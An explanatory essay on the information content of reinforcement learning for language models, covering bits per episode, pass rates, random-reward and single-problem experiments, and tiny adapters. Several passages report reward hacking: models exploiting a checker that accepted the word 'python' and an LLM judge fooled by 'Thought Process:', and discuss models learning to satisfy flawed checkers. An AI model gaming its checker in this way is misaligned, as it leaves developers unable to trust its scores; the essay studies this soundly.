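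*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts Ord's count and argues that the few bits from RL are directly relevant to the task. It argues that RL improves only a few skills because developers reward only a few kinds of task, and that pretraining seems to generalise better because its text covers so many. If so, RL on a much wider range of tasks would improve a wider range of skills, even with the same number of bits per episode. If the shortage of bits is the cause, widening the range would mean learning less about each task. Comparing narrow and broad RL runs with the same number of episodes would help decide between the two explanations.

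### The pass rate and a mistaken crossover

The length of an episode is only one reason why RL provides few bits. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, separates it from another by writing

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

A sample in pretraining is a single token with the correct continuation, while a sample in RL is a whole episode, so long episodes reduce the number of samples per FLOP. Patel argues that each RL sample also provides few bits for most of training, because a model that isn't yet good at a task hardly ever succeeds.

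He imagines teaching an untrained model to complete "The sky is". With 100,000 equally likely tokens, seeing the correct token provides 16.6 bits. In RL, the model would guess a token and learn only whether it was right, which provides an average of 0.00018 bits per guess. It would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of guessing the correct token at least once. Nobody trains a language model this way, but a model could be in a similar position on a long programming task if it almost never produced a working program.

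Patel charted the two kinds of training at every pass rate. For pretraining he plotted −log₂ p, the information gained from seeing a correct answer that the model had given probability p. For RL he plotted H(p). The curves cross at 50%, and above that RL appears to provide more information. At a pass rate of 90%, the chart shows 0.47 bits for RL and 0.15 for pretraining.

Several readers pointed out that this crossover is a mistake. The pretraining curve gives the information from one outcome, in which the answer with probability p turns out to be correct, while the RL curve is an average over success and failure. A fair comparison uses averages for both.

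Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Seeing the correct answer provides 1, 1.74 or 2.32 bits, depending on which it is, and the average is 1.49 bits. If the model gives its most probable answer and learns only whether it was right, it gets 1 bit. In RL, the model instead samples its answer according to these probabilities, which reduces the average further, to 0.91 bits.

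The same holds for any set of answers, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether a guess was right. For a guess with probability p of being correct,

information from the full answer = H(p) + (1 − p) × R

where R is the remaining uncertainty, after a wrong guess, about which of the other answers is correct. In the example, H(0.5) is 1 bit and the second term adds 0.49. R can't be negative, so pass or fail never provides more than the full answer does. The two are equal when there are only two possible answers, since ruling one out then reveals the other.

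Patel then redrew the chart with pass rate on a logarithmic axis, assuming that each tenfold rise takes about the same amount of compute. On this chart, RL looks informative only in a thin slice at the end of training. Readers questioned this assumption too, because the known scaling laws describe a model's loss or error rate, not its pass rate. If going from 90% to 99% takes as much compute as going from zero to 90%, the model spends much more of its training where scores are informative. How thin the slice is remains unclear, but neither objection changes the fact that a model learns very little by RL from tasks it almost never solves.

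*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a small experiment in which a simple neural network had to memorise one random number. When training supplied the number itself, the network needed two episodes, whether there were 10, 100 or 500 possibilities. When the feedback was only whether each guess was right, it needed 19, 129 and 599 episodes respectively. Guessing without repeats would find one number among 100 after about 50 tries on average, so the network fell well short of the best possible use of its feedback. Memorising an arbitrary number is close to the worst case for RL, because no prior knowledge makes one guess better than another.

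The comparison with full answers also assumes someone can supply them. For a hard problem, there may be a way to check a solution but no solution to learn from, so the model has to find one itself. *sft v rl* shows that this removes most of the advantage of full answers. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a correct solution provides 6.6 bits, but finding it takes about 100 attempts. That is 0.066 bits per attempt, while the score in RL could have provided 0.08.

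The pass rate also helps explain some common training practices. Developers often give a model harder tasks as it improves, which keeps its pass rate away from both extremes. In self-play, where a game-playing program trains against a copy of itself, each side wins about half the time however strong the program becomes. Mid-training on examples of a new kind of task can raise the pass rate enough for RL to begin. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes this role as increasingly important.

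A score also provides little information when a model almost always passes. At a pass rate of 99%, it provides 0.08 bits on average, the same as at 1%, and at 99.9% it provides about 0.01 bits. Ord notes in a footnote that many practical uses need a reliability above 99%, so making a good model dependable could take a great many episodes.

### Converting compute share into information share

With the pass rate and the length of episodes, one can calculate the information share that corresponds to any given compute share:

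RL bits / pretraining bits = (RL FLOPs / pretraining FLOPs) × h / (k × L × b)

Here h is the average number of bits per episode, which is at most 1 for a pass-or-fail reward. L is the average length of an episode in tokens, and b is the number of bits per token of pretraining, which Ord puts at 3. The factor k corrects for RL using more compute per token than pretraining, and is about 1.33 when RL uses 8N FLOPs per token.

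When RL and pretraining receive equal compute and each RL episode is 10,000 tokens long, RL provides at most about one bit for every 40,000 from pretraining, an information share of about 0.0025%. At a million tokens per episode, the maximum share is a hundredth of that.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit for each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes and uses the total to predict how small an add-on could store what a model learns from RL. At three bits per token, the pretraining text could have supplied about 44 trillion bits. RL's information share was therefore about one part in ten million, tens of thousands of times smaller than its already small compute share.

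The table applies the formula to several cases. The first row uses the shorter of the average lengths assumed earlier for R1-Zero, and the others are invented.

| RL's compute share | Tokens per episode | Pass rate | RL's information share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 5,000 | 50% | 1 part in 8 million |
| 9% | 10,000 | 50% | 1 part in 400,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 50% | 1 part in 40,000 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1% | 1 part in 500,000 |
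| 50% | 100,000 | 50% | 1 part in 400,000 |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 part in 4 million |

The run with a 50% compute share and episodes of 100,000 tokens uses ten times as much compute for RL as the run with a 9% share, but each episode is ten times as long. The number of episodes is therefore the same, and the extra compute provides no additional bits. If the episodes grow to a million tokens instead, the compute share still rises from 9% to 50%, but the information share falls to a tenth of its former level. A developer who moves from maths problems to long programming projects could easily produce a change in this direction.

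RL's share could exceed the "at most" figures in the table. One bit per episode is a true ceiling, but three bits per token is an estimate of how surprising the text is, and a model can't learn from all of that surprise. For example, nothing in a sentence that begins "Bob's favourite colour is" lets a reader predict which colour comes next. If only 1% of pretraining's bits were useful to the model, and every bit from RL was, RL's share in the third row would rise to about 0.25%, which is still very small but a hundred times the figure in the table. The calculation is therefore much stronger evidence that the share is tiny than it is of the share's exact size.

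A constant shortage of bits can't explain why each tenfold increase in RL compute gave OpenAI's o1 a fairly modest gain. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. A flatter curve requires the number of bits per FLOP to fall as training goes on.

Longer episodes flatten the curve of performance against compute. R1-Zero's episodes became longer as it trained. If episode length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute brings only ten times as many episodes. If performance depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes, each tenfold increase in compute would then improve performance half as much as it would with episodes of a fixed length. Pass rates close to 100% would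 flatten the curve further.

### Raising the ceiling

The limit of one bit per episode comes from scoring each episode only as pass or fail. A score with more possible values can provide more. In theory, a 32-bit number could provide 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. But in the number-memorising experiment, giving partial credit for getting closer to the target worked far worse than pass or fail. The network took about 7,000 episodes to learn one number out of 10 and had still failed after 10,000 episodes when there were 100, apparently because it settled on answers close to the target.

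Scoring the steps of a solution separately raises the limit further. Fifty steps, each marked right or wrong, could provide up to 50 bits if the training procedure keeps the marks separate. If it instead adds them up and gives every token the same total, only 51 totals are possible, so the limit drops to 5.7 bits.

Written feedback can provide even more information, since a 100-token critique could contain about 300 bits if its words were as hard to predict as ordinary pretraining text. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes one way to use it. After a failed attempt, the same model receives the error message or a judge's comments, which change its predictions for each token. Training then moves the predictions it makes without the feedback towards these better-informed ones, so the model gets a separate correction for each token. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement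 Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to revised answers, so that the model learns to write on its first try what it would otherwise write only after a critique.

The data-processing inequality applies here too, so the corrections can't contain more information about the task than the feedback did, however many tokens they cover. They help only if the feedback improves the model's predictions, a condition that *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) makes explicit.

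The self-distillation method also beat ordinary RL on tasks scored only as pass or fail. It did this by showing the model one of its own successful attempts as feedback on a failed one. The checker still supplied at most one bit per attempt, so ordinary RL must be limited at least partly by how it uses the bits it gets.

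## What the bit count leaves out

RL often works much faster than its bit count suggests. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. In 300 training steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose 29.1 percentage points from 49.4%, and the improvement was already large after 50 steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which copied the settings, lists 128 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. Fifty steps therefore produce 102,400 scores, which carry at most 102,400 bits. At three bits per token, about 70 pages of ordinary text contain as much, and no one would expect 70 more pages of pretraining to improve a model noticeably.

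A low bit count does not necessarily mean that reinforcement learning has little influence on a model. The count treats all bits as equally useful, and it measures how much a trainer can specify rather than how much the model changes. It also covers only the reward, and expressing it as a share hides the absolute amount.

### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first accepted reasoning like Ord's and was puzzled by RL's success. He begins his explanation with a difference in signal-to-noise ratio. In his account, success or failure is almost always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining text is not. For someone who wants the model to succeed at a task, pretraining therefore provides a faint signal amid a lot of noise, while RL provides a single bit that is all signal.

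Millidge compares RL to an effect seen late in pretraining. When developers reduce the size of the updates, the noise averages out across them and the model's predictions suddenly improve. He thinks that RL likewise lets the model pick up distinctions that noise had hidden, but concentrates the improvement on the rewarded task instead of spreading it thinly over every kind of text. That would explain why the gains are fast and often narrow. However, in a discussion published as Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that some generalisation from RL is already visible in practice.

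As evidence, Millidge points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, with a correction on every token, works less well than the policy gradient. This supports him less than it seems to, because the model wrote those attempts itself. Copying them adds no information about the task beyond the scores, and leaving out the failures loses some information. The comparison is better evidence that the number of corrected tokens is a poor measure of information.

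With equal compute and episodes of 10,000 tokens, pretraining supplies 40,000 times as many bits as RL, but a difference in relevance could still offset that gap. If only one pretraining bit in 40,000 were relevant to some trait, and every RL bit were, the two stages would supply equal amounts of relevant information. That is conceivable for a narrow trait, such as whether an assistant flatters a user who has a weak business plan. But most RL scores are irrelevant to that trait too, since a score on a maths problem contains no information about flattery. The share of relevant bits therefore differs from trait to trait, and there is no obvious way to measure it.

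Relevance alone also can't explain why RL fails at some tasks. Every reward for speaking good English would be relevant to that skill, yet RL can't teach a language to an untrained model. Millidge accepts this and says RL succeeds only where the desired behaviour is already a few bits away from the base model.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of that condition in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They gave the same RL to versions of the language model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training, rewarding correct answers to newly generated arithmetic problems. A version from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on average. A version from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at only 2.5% but gained 79.5 points.

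Low pass rates make scores uninformative, which may partly explain why the early version learned so little. They can't fully explain it, because two other versions both started at a pass rate of 3.5%, where a score provides about 0.22 bits, and reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. One version could learn much more from those bits than the other.

Millidge's account also assumes, as he acknowledges, that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. In practice, the reward contains information about what the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of checkers that make mistakes and found that random mistakes mostly slow learning. One model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% when none were reversed.

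Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit are much worse. In one experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model ended with an accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. In another, the judge was a language model, and certain opening phrases could make it accept wrong answers. Eventually 94% of the answers consisted of the words "Thought Process:". The bits in these runs were as concentrated as Millidge describes, but on the wrong target, and a high signal-to-noise ratio only helps a model reach that target sooner.

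### Specifying and changing

Suppose a developer fixes the base model, the tasks, the algorithm and the random numbers before an RL run, so that only the scores can vary. With n pass-or-fail scores there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of scores, so the run can produce at most 2ⁿ different models. This limits how finely the developer can specify the result, but not how much the possible results can differ from one another or from the base model. One bit is enough to choose between a scrupulously honest model and one that lies habitually, provided the base model can already behave in both ways.

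Identifying a behaviour that occurs in one attempt in a million takes only about 20 bits, but the model needs about a million attempts, on average, to produce it once. For behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does, finding an example is a much greater obstacle than the number of bits.

A simple choice of method can change a model's accuracy substantially. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it can't run the program and has to predict the output itself. Shao and colleagues found that it got 60.9% of these answers right, but only 35.0% of those in ordinary language. When they forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python," accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any further training. The same sentence reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The sentence only selects a method, and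 how well that method works depends on the model's earlier training.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such choices in a model already trained with RL. RL had raised the model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the model had also begun to habitually start its answers with "Alright". Starting the base model's answers with this word and letting it write the rest recovered 35% of the accuracy gain.

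Next, they let the base model write but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The answers nearly doubled in length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504. The base model had to continue from each substituted token, so a few changes could redirect a whole answer.

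Four per cent of 6,217 tokens is still about 250 choices per answer, and the right choice depends on the context, so RL did much more than change a single setting. When the researchers used the base model's first choice at the same places, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the RL-trained model's choices. Inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't match the RL-trained model's choices either. RL had evidently taught the model what to prefer in many kinds of situation, while the model still did nearly all of the writing with abilities it already had.

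Whatever the scores leave unspecified depends on the base model and the training procedure. So if RL provides few bits, the developer has only coarse control over the outcome, but RL could still have a large effect. This is uncomfortable because the model may change a great deal in ways nobody chose.

### Information from outside the reward

The limit of one bit per episode applies to text that the model wrote, but an agent also reads web pages, files and error messages. Ord's figures for METR's tests imply that o3 read about 15 million tokens per task. If these were as informative as pretraining text, they would contain 45 million bits, compared with one bit from the score. But much of this text would be repetition, and the update normally trains the model only on the tokens it wrote, so what it reads can affect the weights only by affecting what it writes.

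Suppose an error message gives the correct name of a command, and the model uses it to complete the task. Training then makes the model more likely to use that name in similar situations. The reward contributed at most one bit, while the name came from the error message. Because of such cases, the reward's bit count underestimates what an agent can learn from RL, though it is hard to tell by how much.

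The task prompt also provides information, and the training algorithm has its own biases. The best evidence that both matter comes from experiments in which the reward contains no useful information.

### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rules for scoring its attempts and kept everything else the same.

| An attempt scored 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
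|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer was the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a simulated coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put an answer, right or wrong, in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Mao and colleagues prove that such a reward provides no information about which answers are correct. Training with it never uses the answer key, so replacing the key would not change the training.

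Random rewards did little for most of the other models that Shao and colleagues tested. The Llama and OLMo models hardly improved, and some got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself gained much less on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than its training data. The rewards other than the correct one changed its score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

These results weaken one argument for Millidge's account. If random rewards can produce most of a rapid gain, the speed of the gain isn't evidence that the reward's bits were relevant, at least for this model and this test.

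Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of coin-toss rewards to clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out on average, because each attempt is as likely to be pushed up as down. Under a common setting, an update gains nothing from raising a token's probability by more than a fifth. A token at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but for a token at 85% the limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits increases in the probability of rare choices but not common ones, and random pushes add up to a drift towards what the model already tends to do. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards raised the share of answers containing Python from 65% to as much as 95.6%. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and runs got better or worse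 by chance.

Chen and colleagues disagree. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary update's. Accuracy often rose in runs without clipping, and some runs with clipping lost accuracy. Random rewards also improved a version of Llama that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though training became unstable and performance collapsed soon afterwards.

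Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces fewer wrong answers that they could reward by accident. They calculate the average damage as n(G − n)/G, where n of G attempts are correct. But this equals the total push that the correct attempts would have received from accurate rewards, so on average random rewards leave no push towards correct answers, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula helps explain why stronger models have steadier results, but not why their scores rise.

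A third explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining and that training with random rewards helped it recall the answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama could reconstruct 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only accurate rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a Qwen model trained with uninformative or wrong rewards and found a group of middle layers that appeared to trigger the recall of stored answers. They could increase or reduce the effect by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in these layers. They found no similar mechanism in Llama or OLMo.

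Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but it can't explain every case. Mao and colleagues also used newly generated problems, and one version of OLMo-2, from shortly after the start of mid-training, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. But four of its eight runs produced most of that gain, and average results for twelve mid-training versions ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

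In another experiment, researchers trained two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training, on the same stored attempts with the same coin-toss rewards. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Because the texts and rewards were identical, the difference must have come from the models.

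A short instruction in the prompt also determined whether this training could have a large effect. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem and show the reasoning. The model had nothing to solve, and its rewards were still random, but its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run.

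Picking the best run requires test scores, which contain information about correct answers, but choosing one run out of 32 takes at most five bits. In this case, five bits were enough to find a model that scored more than three times as high as the original.

Some of these gains look less impressive given how poorly the models scored at the start. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the original experiments, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen that don't reflect any real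 improvement in ability. The version published at a machine-learning conference that year recommends that researchers include a run with uninformative rewards as a control.

This is a good reason to discount the gains if the question is about abilities, but a weaker one if it is about dispositions, because a disposition is a tendency to choose some available behaviours over others. A training procedure that strengthens existing habits regardless of the reward could in principle strengthen a bad habit that no one rewarded. These experiments didn't test that, since they measured only accuracy and style on mathematics and similar tasks.

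### Training on a single problem

Accurate rewards can also have a large effect while providing very little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller Qwen mathematics model repeatedly on a single problem. With the best problem, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems. Every problem they tried on its own raised accuracy by about 30 points or more, except for a few on which the model hardly ever earned a reward.

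One of these problems asks for the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. The answer key has 12.8 miles per hour, though 12.7 is more accurate. The model made 1,024 attempts per step over 1,540 steps, so a count of one bit per attempt would give about 1.6 million bits. But the scores could reveal only which answer to this one problem was accepted. Before training, the model already gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so for practical purposes the reward provided about four bits in the entire run.

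The model was already answering the training problem correctly almost every time before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different training problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By then, the training scores contained almost no new information.

Late in training, the model's solutions to the sail problem became long stretches of gibberish in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. Its solutions to the test problems stayed readable. The reward depended only on the final answer to the sail problem, so it did not favour readable working over gibberish.

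Much of the gain came from better use of existing abilities. Wang and colleagues found that a large part of it came from learning to present answers in the required format, as it did in training on the full set of problems. They also trained the model with no reward, only a term that encourages more varied token choices, and its accuracy rose by 27.4 points. Shao and colleagues found that training on one problem seldom helped models outside the Qwen family, although Wang and colleagues improved a small Llama model this way.

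*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one carefully chosen maths problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. This supports the objection to Ord that RL can produce broad gains even from few bits.

### A small share of a very large number

RL's information share depends on the amount of pretraining as well as the amount of RL. If DeepSeek-AI had pretrained R1-Zero's base model on twice as much text, RL's share would have been half as large, but the same RL run could still have supplied just as many bits. Whether RL could give a model a particular goal therefore depends on whether it supplies enough bits, not on its share of the total. A small amount of information can have large effects, as it does in the genome.

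For R1-Zero, the limit was between 1.4 million and 5.3 million bits, depending on its mix of tasks. At three bits per token, a 500-token page contains 1,500 bits, so even the lower figure is equivalent to more than 900 pages. A page or two would be enough to describe most goals in some detail, and the description could be much shorter for a model that already has the relevant concepts. Picking out one goal from a million that the model can represent takes only about 20 bits.

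This argument shows only that the scores could carry enough information to shape a model's goals. Nearly all of R1-Zero's bits were about the answers to particular problems and may have had little to do with its goals. Scores can favour one goal over another only when the two goals lead to different scores. When they don't, as with the goals of being truly helpful and of merely getting people to call the model helpful, more episodes can't favour either one.

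A model that tries to give correct answers and one that tries to give answers the checker will accept earn the same scores if the checker is perfect. Real checkers make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500 problems, and a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Even with an error rate of 1%, a run as long as R1-Zero's would include about 53,000 episodes with a wrong score. Those episodes could provide far more than the 20 bits needed to tell the two goals apart, but they would favour the model that tries to satisfy the checker.

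## How far reinforcement learning moves weights, outputs and scores

The number of bits in a run's scores limits how much RL can teach a model, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned. To measure that, researchers have to compare the trained model with the original, using their weights, the probabilities they give to different answers, or their test results. The same change can look tiny in one comparison and very large in another.

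### An adapter with room to spare

LoRA is a way of fine-tuning that freezes the model's own weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix W, the adapter supplies a correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed number, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, and the correction to each weight is proportional to the product of one entry from B and one from A. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million weights, but its rank-1 correction takes only 8,192 numbers.

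Thinking Machines Lab used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, comparing full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with adapters of different ranks. The rank-1 adapter matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on the harder MATH set. The MATH run made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so its scores carried at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had 3 million parameters. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model and harder problems, the learning curves were almost identical for every rank, and the models with adapters learned to backtrack and check their work just as the fully fine-tuned ones did. *Tina* reports that RL through LoRA made a model with only 1.5 billion parameters competitive with other RL-trained models built on the same base.

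In SFT, by contrast, low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity. This difference is consistent with estimates of how much information SFT and RL supply. Neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, so a rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits. By the lab's estimate, example text supplies roughly one bit per token, so 6 million tokens would fill the adapter. RL would need 6 million attempts to fill it, more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in all of its training.

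Rank-1 fine-tuning matched full fine-tuning, as the bit count predicts, but this isn't a strict test. The adapter had room for almost 20 times as many bits as the scores could carry, so it would have done equally well if the model had learned a hundredth as much. Capacity also isn't the only requirement, because adapters attached only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, did worse than adapters of the same size elsewhere in the model. The lab warns that the figure of one bit per episode may hold only for policy gradients, since a method that trained the model to predict what it will observe could extract more.

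### Thirteen trained numbers

A stricter test needs an adapter much smaller than the reward's supposed information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built one that can shrink to a single number. They begin by decomposing each weight matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them, and keep the two strongest. The correction to the matrix is then

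W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the chosen directions, and P₁, P₂ and so on are small random matrices that never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many weight matrices share these numbers. Each trained number therefore scales a preset change in many parts of the model at once.

Training only 13 parameters with RL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%, and training just one raised it by about 4%. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

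The scores could have supplied far more than 208 bits. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and the model went through them three times with four attempts at each, which makes 90,000 scores and at most 90,000 bits. A model that passes 76% of the time gets at most 0.8 bits per score, which lowers the limit to about 72,000 bits. But everything the model learned from the scores had to fit into 208 bits. The researchers added less than three bits of their own by trying seven learning rates and keeping the best. The random matrices added no information, because nobody chose them to suit the task.

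The upper limit on the information RL could have taught this model was hundreds of times what the model needed to learn for most of the gain. The information share of such a run therefore looks even smaller than it does when estimated from the reward count, yet performance hardly suffers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. Other experiments similarly found that a few bits can redirect abilities a model already has.

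The 15-point gain calls for some caution, however, because another table in the same paper gives the untrained model a score of 88.2% on GSM8K, not 76%. The 13-number version scores 91.8% in that table, a gain of only 3.6 points. The paper copied the 88.2% from an earlier study, which may have used different prompts or marking. If so, a good part of the 15-point gain could come from learning to present answers in the form the checker expects.

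Harder problems give better evidence. In that table, Morris and colleagues trained on the most difficult part of a larger collection and averaged the results over six maths tests:

| Numbers trained in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 392 | 54.4% |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. These fractions are approximate because the first and last rows again come from the earlier study, but a difference in how the tests were marked could hardly account for most of a ten-point gain on all six.

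Other models needed more numbers. A Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained only 29% of the full improvement from 196 numbers, but 70% from 392. Llama barely improved with fewer than five numbers and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many numbers as Llama for the same performance. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which is also a suspected reason for its gains from random rewards. Larger Qwen models needed fewer numbers than smaller ones to approach their best results, so a model with a trillion parameters might need only a handful for many tasks. That extrapolation is based only on maths tasks. The experiments didn't test whether RL could change a model's character with so few numbers, though other researchers have done that with rank-1 adapters and SFT.

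### Why examples need more room than scores

SFT on GSM8K did much worse with the same small adapters. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. This seems odd at first, because worked solutions contain far more information than marks do.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between SFT and RL to the kind of information each provides. An example solution contains a method along with a particular wording, layout and order of steps, and doesn't show which of these matter. SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it, so a small adapter uses up capacity on details. In RL, updates repeatedly reinforce whatever tends to go with success, while their effects on everything else mostly cancel. The adapter then has to store only what separates good attempts from bad ones.

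This is close to Millidge's argument that the reward is a small amount of signal with little noise, and gives it some experimental support that the speed of RL alone could not. However, the SFT runs used solutions that the model hadn't written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own answers might give different results. Training a 13-number adapter by SFT on the model's own successful attempts would show how much of the gap comes from the scores and how much from the unfamiliar text.

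### Which weights change without an adapter

RL that trains all the weights also seems to leave most of them unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven different algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the parameters changed. The changes were spread through nearly all of the weight matrices, and runs with different data, random seeds or algorithms changed far more of the same weights than chance would produce.

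*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that RL left more than 70% of the weights at their starting values, whereas SFT changed them densely. A second run from the same starting point could adjust only the weights that RL had changed the first time. The second model performed about as well as the first, and over 99.9% of its weights matched the first model's to within 0.0001. High agreement was likely in any case, since most of the weights hadn't moved in either run and RL moves the others very little. But the experiment does show that the model didn't need changes to the weights held fixed in the second run.

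The fraction of changed weights does not measure how much the model learned from RL. Specifying an arbitrary fifth of 7 billion weights takes about 5 billion bits, more than any reward could supply in a run of ordinary length. The choice of weights must therefore come almost entirely from the base model and the training procedure, which also explains why different runs change many of the same weights.

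Part of the sparsity may also come from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can represent are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is within the range that Morris and colleagues tried, one update moves a weight by about a millionth. A weight of 0.02 would then need about 60 updates in the same direction before its stored value changed. Many weights that look unchanged may therefore have moved slightly and been rounded back, in which case the sparsity would reflect how small RL's changes are rather than how few weights it changes.

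The two kinds of study also seem to contradict each other. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes to almost every matrix were nearly full-rank, which means that a few columns and rows multiplied together can't reproduce them. Yet a rank-1 adapter, which can change a matrix only by the product of one column and one row, learned equally well. Many different changes to the weights probably produce nearly the same improvement, and ordinary training finds a complicated one because nothing steers it toward a simple one. If so, measuring how much the weights moved is a poor way to estimate how much movement the improvement required.

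### The distance between two sets of answers

Since different weights can produce the same behaviour, it makes sense to measure the behaviour directly. KL divergence does this by comparing the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to the same answers. If the base model writes an answer y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model writes it with probability π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) × log₂(π(y) / π₀(y))

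with the sum taken over all possible answers. An answer that has become eight times as probable contributes three bits, weighted by how often the trained model now gives it.

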